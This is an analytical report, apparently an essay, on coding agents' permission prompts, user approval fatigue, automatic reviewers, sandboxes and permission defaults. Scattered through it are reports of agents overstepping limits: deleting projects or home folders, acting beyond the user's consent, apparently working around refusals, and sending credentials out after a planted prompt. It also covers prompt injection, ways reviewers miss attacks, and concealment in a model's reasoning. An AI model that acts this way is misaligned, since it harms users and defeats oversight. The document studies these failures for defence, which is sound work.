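Many users don't answer the prompts at all, and those who do rarely refuse. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. The rise could mean that users were paying less attention, that the agent was proposing better commands, or that the mix of prompts had changed.

The mix probably did change, because users can write rules that let certain commands run without asking. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created such a rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic puts those who allow every shell command at 5%, and those who allow any command that starts with the name of a programming language, such as Python, at another 43%. The second kind of rule is hardly narrower than the first, since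 a Python program can delete files, send data or start other programs. A programmer who would never allow all deletions may have allowed them with such a rule.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. If users in the other three quarters caught dangerous commands at the testers' rate of 13.6%, manual approval would catch only about 10% of dangerous commands across all sessions. This estimate is rough because some of the sessions with checks off presumably ran in containers where the agent could do little harm.

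OpenAI found the same habits among users of Codex. According to Trębacz and colleagues, some users switched to full access, where the sandbox no longer blocks anything, and others approved commands without understanding them. A sizable minority inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One user's settings always allowed a command that started a second copy of Codex with its protections off.

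A strict default can lead to less oversight than a moderate one. Someone whose agent asks before every network request may stop the prompts by turning off all the checks, including the one before a mass deletion. The default permissions are then a poor guide to how people use the product.

### What programmers say, and what goes wrong

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests.

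Programmers seem to save their attention for the prompts that look important. Of those surveyed, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. The testers' results suggest that programmers may be worse at this than they think, though the survey covered different people from the testers, and they were working on their own projects.

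Deadlines can also lead people to review less. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something, so they read none of the agent's work and only tested it afterwards. Another refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on, and the programmer believed it had found a way around the refusals. Agents often continue by another, legitimate route after a refusal, but a user who can't tell whether an agent has done this or bypassed the refusal has less reason to read the next prompt.

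Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a preference. For example, a product might offer to stop asking about deletions after a programmer has approved 40 in a row. That offer is reasonable if the programmer read all 40 requests, but if they stopped reading after ten, the product would be basing a permanent rule on approvals given out of fatigue.

Some of the consequences appear in public complaints. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. The reports included 158 confirmed incidents. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was beyond repair.

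Zhong and colleagues identified user review as a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without approval. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show the code inside the script. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

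These reports don't show whether approval prompts prevent harm, because people don't post complaints when a prompt works, and the number of people using each setting is unknown. Eighty people suffered or risked harm with approval off, and prompts might have saved some of them. But people often turn approval off because of the prompts, and in the other cases a prompt appeared and didn't help. User review was also the least common of the three sources of failure. The model was a factor in 168 reports, and the software around it in 218.

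### What an approval rate can prove

The 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users is, by itself, weak evidence that many of them are clicking by reflex. Anthropic suggests that the rate means this, and many users may well be doing so. But if one proposed command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer who refuses only harmful commands will approve 99.9% of all commands. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which isn't subject to fatigue, approved about 99% of the actions it judged, a higher rate than Claude Code's users.

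The same problem affects the comparison with plans. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, against 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more, which is plausible because a plan is easier to understand and comes at a natural pause. But a plan also contains many choices that the user might want to change, and rejecting it may just be a way to ask for a revision. A user who reviewed both with equal care would therefore still reject a larger share of plans than of commands.

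Measuring attention requires knowing which actions people should have refused. The planted command is therefore much better evidence, because every approval of it was a mistake by the study's standard. An employer that plants errors, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, could plant several per person to see whether each person gets worse at catching them over time.

The planted command tests only whether users catch harmful commands, but confirmations also let users express preferences and withhold authorisation. If one command in 1,000 is harmful and users refuse 30, at least 29 of those refusals are of harmless commands. Some may be accidental clicks, but in other cases the programmer may want a different approach or know that a colleague still needs the branch.

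### Whether fewer or clearer prompts would help

If the number of prompts causes the inattention, people should do better when they see fewer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides a small test of this. It analysed how 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

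One group of users reviewed every action. For a second group, a model handled 8 acceptable actions and passed the other 10 to the user, including all 7 that overreached. The second group saw far fewer needless prompts but did no better at rejecting overreach, approving 46% of the overreaching actions compared with 40% in the first group.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data, and saw an average of about 11 prompts. They approved 67% of the overreaching requests that reached them. They had chosen "ask" for most rules, which postponed the decision and may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

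These results are some evidence against the idea that fewer prompts restore attention, but the study took only about 11 minutes, and 18 prompts may be too few for habituation to set in. Several of the overreaching actions were also mild, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which almost everyone approved. The study didn't test how someone would respond after a month with two prompts a day instead of 200.

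Better evidence supports making prompts clearer. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge agents' requests, half of which broke the user's stated rules. People approved 55% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 43% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action. Adding the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps reduced this to 32.5%. Also explaining the combined effect of those steps reduced it to 24%, though this last improvement could be due to chance.

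The clearest prompt took 33 seconds to answer, compared with 16 for the conventional one, and people also refused slightly more legitimate requests. At $60 an hour, the extra time costs about 28 cents. Since the share of unsafe requests that people refused rose from 45% to 76%, the clearest prompt is worth the cost only if the expected harm from an unreviewed action is above roughly 90 cents. It would therefore not be worth using for the routine commands in the earlier example, where the expected harm was 50 cents or less, but it would be for changes to the live customer database, where the expected harm was $5.

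In the study by Hossain and colleagues, a request was as likely to be unsafe as safe, so participants had good reason to keep reading. The researchers note that real users would see far fewer violations, and that habituation would then be the main danger. Nobody has yet shown that a clear prompt still works after users have seen a few hundred harmless ones.

### An argument that serves both sides

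The testers' 13.6% result supports the case for fewer confirmations, because a prompt that catches so little is often not worth the interruption. It also supports the case for more oversight, because it shows that users have much less protection than the prompts suggest. Both sides can agree that developers should stop relying on frequent prompts, but they disagree about what should happen next.

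Out of 1,000 clearly dangerous commands like those in the study, about 864 would get past a person who behaved like the testers, and about 110 would get past the automatic reviewer. If the developer removed the prompts and added nothing, all 1,000 would run unless a sandbox or the agent itself stopped them. The prompts still catch some commands, so their weakness alone doesn't justify having no check.

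The finding also doesn't depend on how capable the agent is. People click through prompts from weak agents too, and weak agents propose more harmful commands, so their users may need a replacement for the prompts more urgently than users of strong agents do. Confirmation fatigue is therefore a reason to change how people oversee all agents, but it doesn't show that more capable agents should have more freedom.

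## What can take the place of a human confirmation

Developers who remove a permission prompt need other ways to catch the agent's errors, obtain the user's authorisation, learn the user's preferences and establish who is responsible. They have mostly turned to automatic reviewers, sandboxes, and asking the user fewer but larger questions.

### One action through Claude Code's auto mode

Suppose the programmer turns on auto mode and tells the agent to "clean up old branches". In March 2026, Anthropic's engineers described what happens to each action the agent then proposes:

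1. Fixed rules. Reading files and searching code go ahead at once, because they change nothing. So do commands that the user has allowed with a narrow rule, such as running the project's tests. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because the reviewer would otherwise never see the riskiest commands.
2. Edits inside the project. These also skip review, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control.
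3. A fast filter. Everything else, including the command to delete the branches, goes to a separate model. It answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. A reasoned check. If the filter objects, the model looks at the same action again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. A denial. The agent learns why the reviewer blocked the action and gets an instruction to find a safer way, without working around the block. Here it might list the branches and ask which ones to delete.
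6. A stop. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user sees ordinary prompts again.

In an unattended session, nobody is available to answer a prompt. Anthropic originally ended such a session when it reached the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now continues without running the blocked action, so reaching the limit no longer brings in a person when supervision is weakest.

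The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. An explanation might persuade the reviewer that the user had implicitly approved the deletion. Results can contain hostile instructions planted in a file or web page, an attack called prompt injection. A separate check scans the results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

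Because the reviewer doesn't see the agent's explanations or the results of its commands, it can't always check the agent's claims. If the agent proposes deleting a branch, the reviewer can't tell whether the branch name came from the server's list or the agent made it up. Even so, in Anthropic's tests the reviewer did worse on overeager actions when it could also read the explanations and results. Claude Code has since begun to supply some facts itself. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, it checks whether there is any and tells the reviewer.

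### How often the reviewer is wrong

In the March tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5%. But the reasoned check lets through some dangerous actions that the filter would have stopped. Of 52 real overeager actions, the complete system missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the filter alone.

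The 17% miss rate represents nine of only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample is also limited to actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful. At the March rates, auto mode would block about 8 of those 10 and about 40 harmless ones, so only about one block in six would be correct. A person who received that many false alarms would probably stop reading them, but the agent usually only has to retry once after each one.

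The reviewer was better at catching errors than at establishing whether the user had authorised an action. In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, it had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. It found apparent approval and didn't check whether that approval covered such a potentially damaging action. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) doesn't mention force-pushing, which overwrites a branch's history on the server. The engineers tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

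Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. These rates aren't comparable with the 17%, because attacks designed to do harm differ from helpful steps that go too far.

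In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from real use, serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%), and this gap appeared at every level of severity. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer projects or more experience.

The flagging could also distort the comparison. If the safety system flagged some sessions because of attempts that the reviewer had blocked, those sessions would add to auto mode's total without containing any harm, and the 2.4% would be low partly for that reason.

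### OpenAI's and Cursor's reviewers

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox and asks for approval when it needs to go outside it, for example to reach a blocked website. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second agent that answers these requests instead of the user. OpenAI calls this change "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox keeps the same limits.

In the illustration from Trębacz and colleagues, 10,000 actions produce 720 requests, and the reviewer denies only 7 of them. After four of those denials, the agent finds a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stops and asks the user.

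OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. OpenAI used synthetic cases because dangerous actions are rare in its internal traffic. Anthropic's auto mode caught 83%, but its cases came from real sessions, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

OpenAI also lets the reviewer see more, including the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can look up missing facts without changing anything. It interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer considers the approval but can still refuse.

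A test by Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, shows that how much a reviewer helps depends on the agent. Prompt injections succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19% of the time with no checks and 5.8% of the time with Auto-review. Against recent Claude models, they succeeded 0.09% of the time with no checks and never in auto mode. The reviewer had almost nothing left to prevent with Claude, which supports the view that a better-trained agent needs less checking against prompt injection. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test.

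*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak at Cursor, another maker of coding tools, describes a small model that reviews an agent's actions. Before deciding whether to allow an action, the model can open files in the project, including a script the agent wants to run. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations are interrupted at least once. Gomes and McPeak give no miss rate, so these figures show how rarely the model interrupts people but not how well it protects them. They also tested its consistency by giving it the same case repeatedly. If it allowed the action six times and blocked it four, they took that as a sign that its instructions were unclear.

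### What a reviewer can know about consent

The reviewers' mistakes about consent might come from poor judgment or missing information. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches. Each task had an answer key that listed what the agent could change, but the user's request often left out some of these limits.

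In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the reviewer approved. After the researchers added that only the user's own files were in scope, the reviewer blocked the same action.

With the original requests, the reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They blocked harmless actions about as often as out-of-scope ones, so there was no clear evidence that they could tell the two apart. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the limit the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

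The researchers then had each reviewer judge the recorded actions again, with and without a sentence stating the limits:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | Limits stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's row covers only 24 out-of-scope actions, and its reviewer was inconsistent, approving 13, 10 and 16 of them when given the same requests three times. Still, both kinds of error decreased in all three products, so missing information explains most of the failures.

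More capable reviewers did not solve the problem. With a stronger OpenAI model, Codex's reviewer approved 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, up from 77. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 with a stronger model, but only because that model refused to answer at the second stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block. Trębacz and colleagues, however, found that more powerful models were better at recognising risk and the user's intent. The findings are compatible if a stronger model can interpret what the user wrote but can't infer a limit the user never mentioned.

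A human confirmation has an advantage here, because the user may know which branches belong to colleagues without having written it down. An automatic reviewer can only enforce consent the user has already given. The best solution is to get that consent before the task starts. When Yang and colleagues stated the limits at the start and reran the tasks, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

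Those are best-case results. The benchmark was ambiguous on purpose, which raised the original error rates, and the researchers took the limits from the answer key, so none were missing. A real programmer would forget some limits and might not know others.

Stating a limit also doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will enforce it. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one test with the limits stated, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. Its explanations were mostly that the action was small or reversible. That is a reasonable way to prevent damage, but it treats low risk as a substitute for permission.

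Claude Code's reviewer requires specific consent to clear a block. According to Anthropic, "you can force-push" isn't enough, because the user must also name the branch. If the user says "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But the reviewer finds the restriction by rereading the conversation each time, so the restriction can be lost when the software shortens a long session. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

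Fixed rules can express only some of what people want. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that programmers write in instruction files for Claude Code with the product's built-in controls. An automated count found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules, and human checks indicated that the true share was well below that. A rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which a control based on commands or locations can't check.

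Automatic reviewers do less to clarify what the user meant or to settle who is responsible. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions unless the request calls for them, so a programmer who never said what "old" meant may get the agent's definition. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and criticised review by language models for low transparency and accountability. A log can show that a model approved the deletion, but somebody still has to decide whether the user, the employer or the developer is responsible for it.

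### What a sandbox guarantees

A sandbox restricts what an agent can do without having to judge each action. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox in which the operating system limits which folders the agent's commands can change and which servers they can contact. The same limits apply to every program those commands start. Both limits are needed because without the network limit, the agent could send out any secret it can read, and without the file limit, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

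The agent can run commands inside the sandbox without asking, which cut prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. The user still gets a prompt when the agent tries to reach something outside it.

A sandbox can also keep credentials away from the agent. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, its requests to a shared code server pass through a separate program. This program first checks, for example, that the agent is pushing only to the branch set for the task, and then adds the real credential itself, so the agent never holds a key that could delete the team's other branches.

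In the earlier example of a customer database, one command in 10,000 was harmful and each harmful command cost $50,000, an expected loss of $5 per command. A reviewer that caught 83% of harmful commands would reduce that loss to 85 cents. Limiting the agent's access so that a harmful command could cost at most $500 would reduce it to 5 cents even without a reviewer, and doing both would bring it below 1 cent.

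A sandbox also works when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt that resembled ordinary work. In 24 of 25 repeated runs, Claude sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server. Anthropic's engineers explain that a defence that relies on the user's intent cannot detect such an attack, because the user gives the instruction. Limits on file or network access would have stopped the transfer.

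Some accidents with Codex also suggest that limiting an agent's access can prevent harm. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often when users had given the agent full access, with neither a sandbox nor Auto-review. The model had tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. The reports don't show how many people used each setting, but a limit on which folders the agent could change would have protected the home folder whatever caused the mistake.

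The guarantee covers only what the boundary forbids. Anthropic describes a case in which data left Claude Cowork, its office-work product, through a server that the sandbox had to allow for the product to work. The sandbox checked where the data was going but not whose account would receive it. The part that failed was one Anthropic had built itself, while the well-tested components in its sandboxes held up. Anthropic has since added the account check, and its engineers now treat approving a destination as permitting everything the agent can do there.

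Containment also makes agents harder to use and sometimes harder to observe. Each new tool needs its own configuration, and tasks that need the network may not work until somebody grants access. Claude Cowork, for example, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files, and companies found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but they can no longer monitor that activity live.

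Anthropic accepts these drawbacks for Cowork because its typical user can't judge whether to approve a shell command when prompted. For programmers, the company relies more on prompts and review.

A sandbox can replace only part of what a confirmation prompt does. It limits the damage from errors, but the agent can still delete the wrong file within its own project. A sandbox also can't establish what the user authorised or prefers, and it shifts responsibility towards whoever set the boundary.

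### Approving a plan

Authorisation and preferences have to come from a person, but the person can give them for a whole task at once. In Claude Code's plan mode, the user can change the agent's plan or send it back before accepting it, and then either approve each edit or let the work continue in auto mode. The second option combines a human decision about what to do with an automatic check on how the agent does it.

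People can skim a plan just as they skim a confirmation prompt. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six described skimming plans, limiting their reading time or skipping the review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect it later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line.

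Felder and colleagues then built a system that marks the agent's assumptions and decisions in the plan and lets the user comment on each one and add tests that the work must pass. Sixteen developers tried both this system and the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code or Codex. Agents carried out all 32 accepted plans with nobody watching.

The researchers checked whether the changes developers requested during review carried through from the accepted plan to the finished work. The agents fulfilled 31 of 33 requests with the structured plans and 11 of 18 with the ordinary ones. Six of the seven unfulfilled requests in ordinary plans concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. With one ordinary plan, the agent wrote code that passed every test for the task but left out the planned web and mobile changes.

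Accepting a plan authorises the work, but somebody still has to compare the result with the plan. The structured system also required agents to record evidence that they had met each criterion, which may explain more of the difference than the human review does. Review and revision took 18 minutes on average, up from 8, and the agents' work cost $4.15 instead of $3.29. At $60 an hour for that time, the total extra cost is between $10 and $11 per plan. This could be worthwhile for a change across a large project, but hardly for deleting a few branches.

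### Judging effects instead of commands

A command's text may not reveal what it will do. The same clean-up command can delete disposable files in one project and source code in another, because a separate file in the project defines what it removes. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a reviewer that judges the effects:

1. The system saves a copy of the agent's working environment.
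2. It runs the command there with the network off and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It writes a short report of changed files, attempted connections and access to sensitive data.
4. A separate model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the model approves, the system keeps the result. If not, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

On a benchmark of 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with this method, compared with 14.8% to 18.8% across five reviewers that read only text, and 19.7% with no reviewer. Auto mode was one of the five, but it was tested with a different reviewing model from the one Anthropic uses, so its result doesn't measure the product as people run it.

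Seeing the effects also prevented false alarms. The researchers built pairs of tasks with the same request and command, where only one task in each pair would do harm. Their reviewer blocked 62% of the harmless versions without the report and 1% with it. The report added about half a second to each command that the reviewer allowed.

The method works only for effects that the system can undo. It can preview the deletion of local files, but not the deletion of branches on the team's server, which happens outside the saved environment. With the network off, the report would show only an attempted connection, so the reviewer would still have to decide about the remote branches without seeing the result.

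Effects can also build up over several steps. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the tool is allowed, so the request looks fine to anyone who sees only the last step, but it breaks the user's rule because the file's contents came from the raw invoice data.

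One system records what the agent does and which files it used to create other files. Before an important action, the system works out the combined effect of the agent's actions and compares it with the user's rules. It then classifies the action as "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". Showing people this information in a prompt helped them refuse more unsafe requests. The system can also work without human confirmation by blocking every action it doesn't classify as allowed.

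In 120 runs in which hostile content steered an agent, the automatic block reduced the share with unauthorised effects from 43.3% to 5%. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, compared with 104 without the block. When the system had incomplete records, it marked more actions as unknown, and the completion rate for legitimate tasks fell to 76.7%. The agents were small models, so stronger ones might produce different results.

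Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. The user would get few prompts, and only for questions the system couldn't settle. They have not tested whether people would answer those prompts well.

### Watching the agent work

A user can also let the agent run and interrupt when it goes wrong, as experienced Claude Code users seem to do more often. By interrupting, the user can correct a misunderstanding or state a preference during the task. This gives little protection against a single fast action, such as a deletion that takes a second.

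It also requires somebody to watch. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) lists real-time monitoring among the kinds of oversight that developers perform, but Felder and colleagues report from interviews that experienced developers rarely do it. Anthropic's engineers expect monitoring to work less well as people run several agents at once.

Making actions reversible gives a slow or absent watcher more time to undo mistakes. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and recycle bins where the task allows. For example, an agent could rename old branches and leave them for a month before deleting them. A colleague who still needed one could recover it during that month, even if nobody was watching when the agent renamed it.

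### Shared blind spots and hidden aims

Developers often build the reviewer from the same model family as the agent. In the test by Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code used the same model for both. If the agent misunderstands what counts as an old branch, the reviewer may make the same mistake.

Trębacz and colleagues reply that the main agent and the reviewer have different jobs. Training rewards the main agent for finishing the task, so it may treat an approval as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. This separation should help with overeagerness, but it can't correct a false belief that both models share. Different information, such as a report of what the command did, can correct it, and so can a person who knows the project.

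A reviewer that shares its agent's blind spots may do well on invented dangers yet miss the agent's real mistakes. Anthropic's 17% error rate comes from real overeager actions, so despite the small sample it is more informative about shared blind spots than a rate from synthetic cases. Anthropic's figure could become outdated when the agent improves. If a new model stops making the obvious mistakes, the remaining ones may be the hardest to recognise, and the reviewer's detection rate could fall without any change to the reviewer.

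Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review should not count as protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims. The reviewer judges only the requests that reach it, and a harmful plan need not produce a request that looks harmful. The researchers recommend additional monitoring, including of the agent's written reasoning.

Anthropic's engineers argue similarly for combining the two kinds of check. A reviewer that ignores the agent's reasoning can block a harmful action even when the reasoning looks innocent, and a monitor that reads the reasoning may detect a bad intention before any action looks harmful. Both checks can fail at once, since Anthropic has seen internal signs of concealment in Mythos Preview when its written reasoning showed none.

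This objection applies at least as strongly to human confirmation, because a user who sees the same innocent-looking request knows no more about the agent's aims and usually has less time to consider the request. Restoring the prompts would therefore add little protection. Limits on access help more, because a credential that can't delete branches works the same way whatever the agent is trying to do. But the agent can still misuse the access its task requires.

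## How developers set permission defaults for different models

Permission defaults in the main coding agents depend only partly on how capable the model is. If capability were the main reason to ask less often, defaults would loosen when a new model came out, and stronger models would have looser defaults than weaker ones. In Claude Code, a session can start in auto mode, which uses an automatic reviewer, only with certain models, but the user's subscription, employer and how they run the agent have also mattered. OpenAI has a similar reviewer for Codex but leaves it off by default.

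### Claude Code's default since 2025

| Date | Starting mode | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manual | Users can turn on a sandbox |
| March 2026 | Manual | Team customers can select auto mode, and others soon afterwards |
| August 14, 2026 | Auto on the Pro, Max and Team plans, Manual elsewhere | Enterprise, API and cloud customers can opt in |
| By September 28, 2026 | Auto on every plan and provider | Manual remains for unsupported models and some kinds of session |

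In October 2025, Anthropic described Claude Code as read-only by default. It asked before changing a file or running any command except a few harmless ones, such as "cat", which displays a file's contents. Anthropic built an optional sandbox to reduce these prompts because constant approvals slowed people down and made them careless, but anyone who didn't turn it on saw as many prompts as before.

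In its March 2026 announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic called the tool's default permissions "purposefully conservative" but acknowledged that they kept people from starting a large task and walking away. Auto mode worked only with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic presented it as safer than skipping every check, which is a weak standard, and still recommended using it in isolated environments.

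By August, after several months of testing, Anthropic had concluded that auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. It then made auto mode the default in new sessions for people who had never chosen a mode. Those who had picked another default kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch. Anthropic gave Enterprise, API and cloud customers more time so that their administrators could review the change.

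According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode on every plan and provider from Claude Code version 2.1.283 onwards. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described the new default on September 28, when that version was already out. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organisations.

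### Which models can use auto mode

Anthropic doesn't support auto mode with Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Haiku 4.5 or the Claude 3 models on any provider. The limits are stricter on Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google Cloud's Agent Platform, three cloud services through which companies use Claude. There, auto mode works only with the Fable models, Haiku 5.5, Opus models from version 4.7 onwards and Sonnet models from version 5 onwards. Sessions with any other model on these services start in Manual, where the programmer approves commands personally.

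Anthropic gives no reason for these limits in its documentation. It may consider the older models too likely to take destructive actions. Opus 4.5 did worse than Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test of destructive actions under time pressure, but so did Opus 4.6, which Anthropic supported when it launched auto mode.

The limits may instead depend on which model reviews the agent's actions. By default, this is Sonnet 5, usually regardless of which model is doing the work. If the provider doesn't offer Sonnet 5, or the customer's own policy excludes it, Claude Code generally uses the session's model as the reviewer, so an old model would be checking its own actions. This could explain why the list is stricter on cloud platforms, where customers may lack access to Sonnet 5. Alternatively, Anthropic may not have wanted to test and maintain the feature for models it expects people to stop using.

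The rule is a threshold, and every model above it gets the same setting. Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's smallest line, starts in auto mode just as a Fable model does. The list follows a model's generation more closely than its size, since it leaves out Opus 4.5, a larger but older model. The cloud list also doesn't name the Mythos models, so the rule as written would start them in Manual, though the omission may only reflect their limited release.

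A rule that covers "Opus 4.7 or later" automatically covers each new Opus model. That is a weakness if a new model can behave worse than an older one, as Mythos 5 did compared with Opus 4.8. Anthropic tests its models before release and can temporarily turn off auto mode from its servers, which makes sessions start in Manual. But the documented rule doesn't require a new model to pass a behavior test.

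### Where the newest model still starts in Manual

Some organisations use a special configuration for HIPAA, the US law that protects health data. Their interactive sessions start in Manual mode even with the newest supported model, unless someone has set a different mode. Programmers at these organisations can still switch to auto mode.

Claude Code can also run from a script with nobody at the keyboard. From version 2.1.302, these runs start in Manual unless the user sets another mode. This tightens the default for some runs, which could previously start in auto mode, for example when the user had turned off usage reporting. Because nobody is there to approve actions, Claude Code in Manual denies any action that needs approval, unless the user has allowed it with a rule or connected some other way of answering. For example, a script meant to delete old branches would probably leave them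 in place.

A few actions need special treatment in every mode, mainly commands to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home folder, the project folder or the root of the file system. In auto mode, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers in time, Claude Code denies the command and tells the agent what to do instead, so an unattended session can continue without the deletion. After three unanswered prompts, it stops prompting and automatically denies such commands until the user sends a new message.

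This rule would help with accidents like the one some Codex users reported, in which the agent deleted a home folder. But it applies only to two standard deletion commands, and other programs can delete the same folders. Users can also weaken it when they launch Claude Code. One setting lets the automatic reviewer decide about critical folders in auto mode. Another, whose name includes the words "even more dangerously", removes the prompt for people who already skip permission checks.

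These exceptions depend on the customer, the setting and the action. Apart from the list of supported models, none of them changes with the model's capability.

### Codex keeps the user as reviewer

Codex has a default preset called Auto, which differs from Claude Code's auto mode. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but a sandbox blocks network access and changes to files elsewhere. Codex asks the user before going beyond those limits. The network restriction was in place by September 2025, when eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5 Codex Update* reported it along with a reduction to three approval modes.

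In the branch clean-up, Codex would need approval to contact the team's server. It would also need approval to delete a local branch, because the sandbox makes the folder containing the project's version history read-only. Under this default, Codex could make ordinary edits without prompting the programmer.

OpenAI recommends the Auto preset for folders under version control and read-only access for all others, presumably because bad edits are harder to undo without version control. Version control is a sensible basis for the default because a stronger model doesn't make lost work easier to recover.

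In April 2026, OpenAI added Auto-review, which sends requests at the boundary to a second model. Trębacz and colleagues explain that users previously had to choose between frequent approvals and full access, and they describe Auto-review as "a safer default". It hasn't become the default for customers, though. In September 2026, OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), a guide in Chinese, still recommended starting with human approval for most tasks. In the ChatGPT desktop app, Auto-review and full access appear in the permissions menu only after users enable them in the settings.

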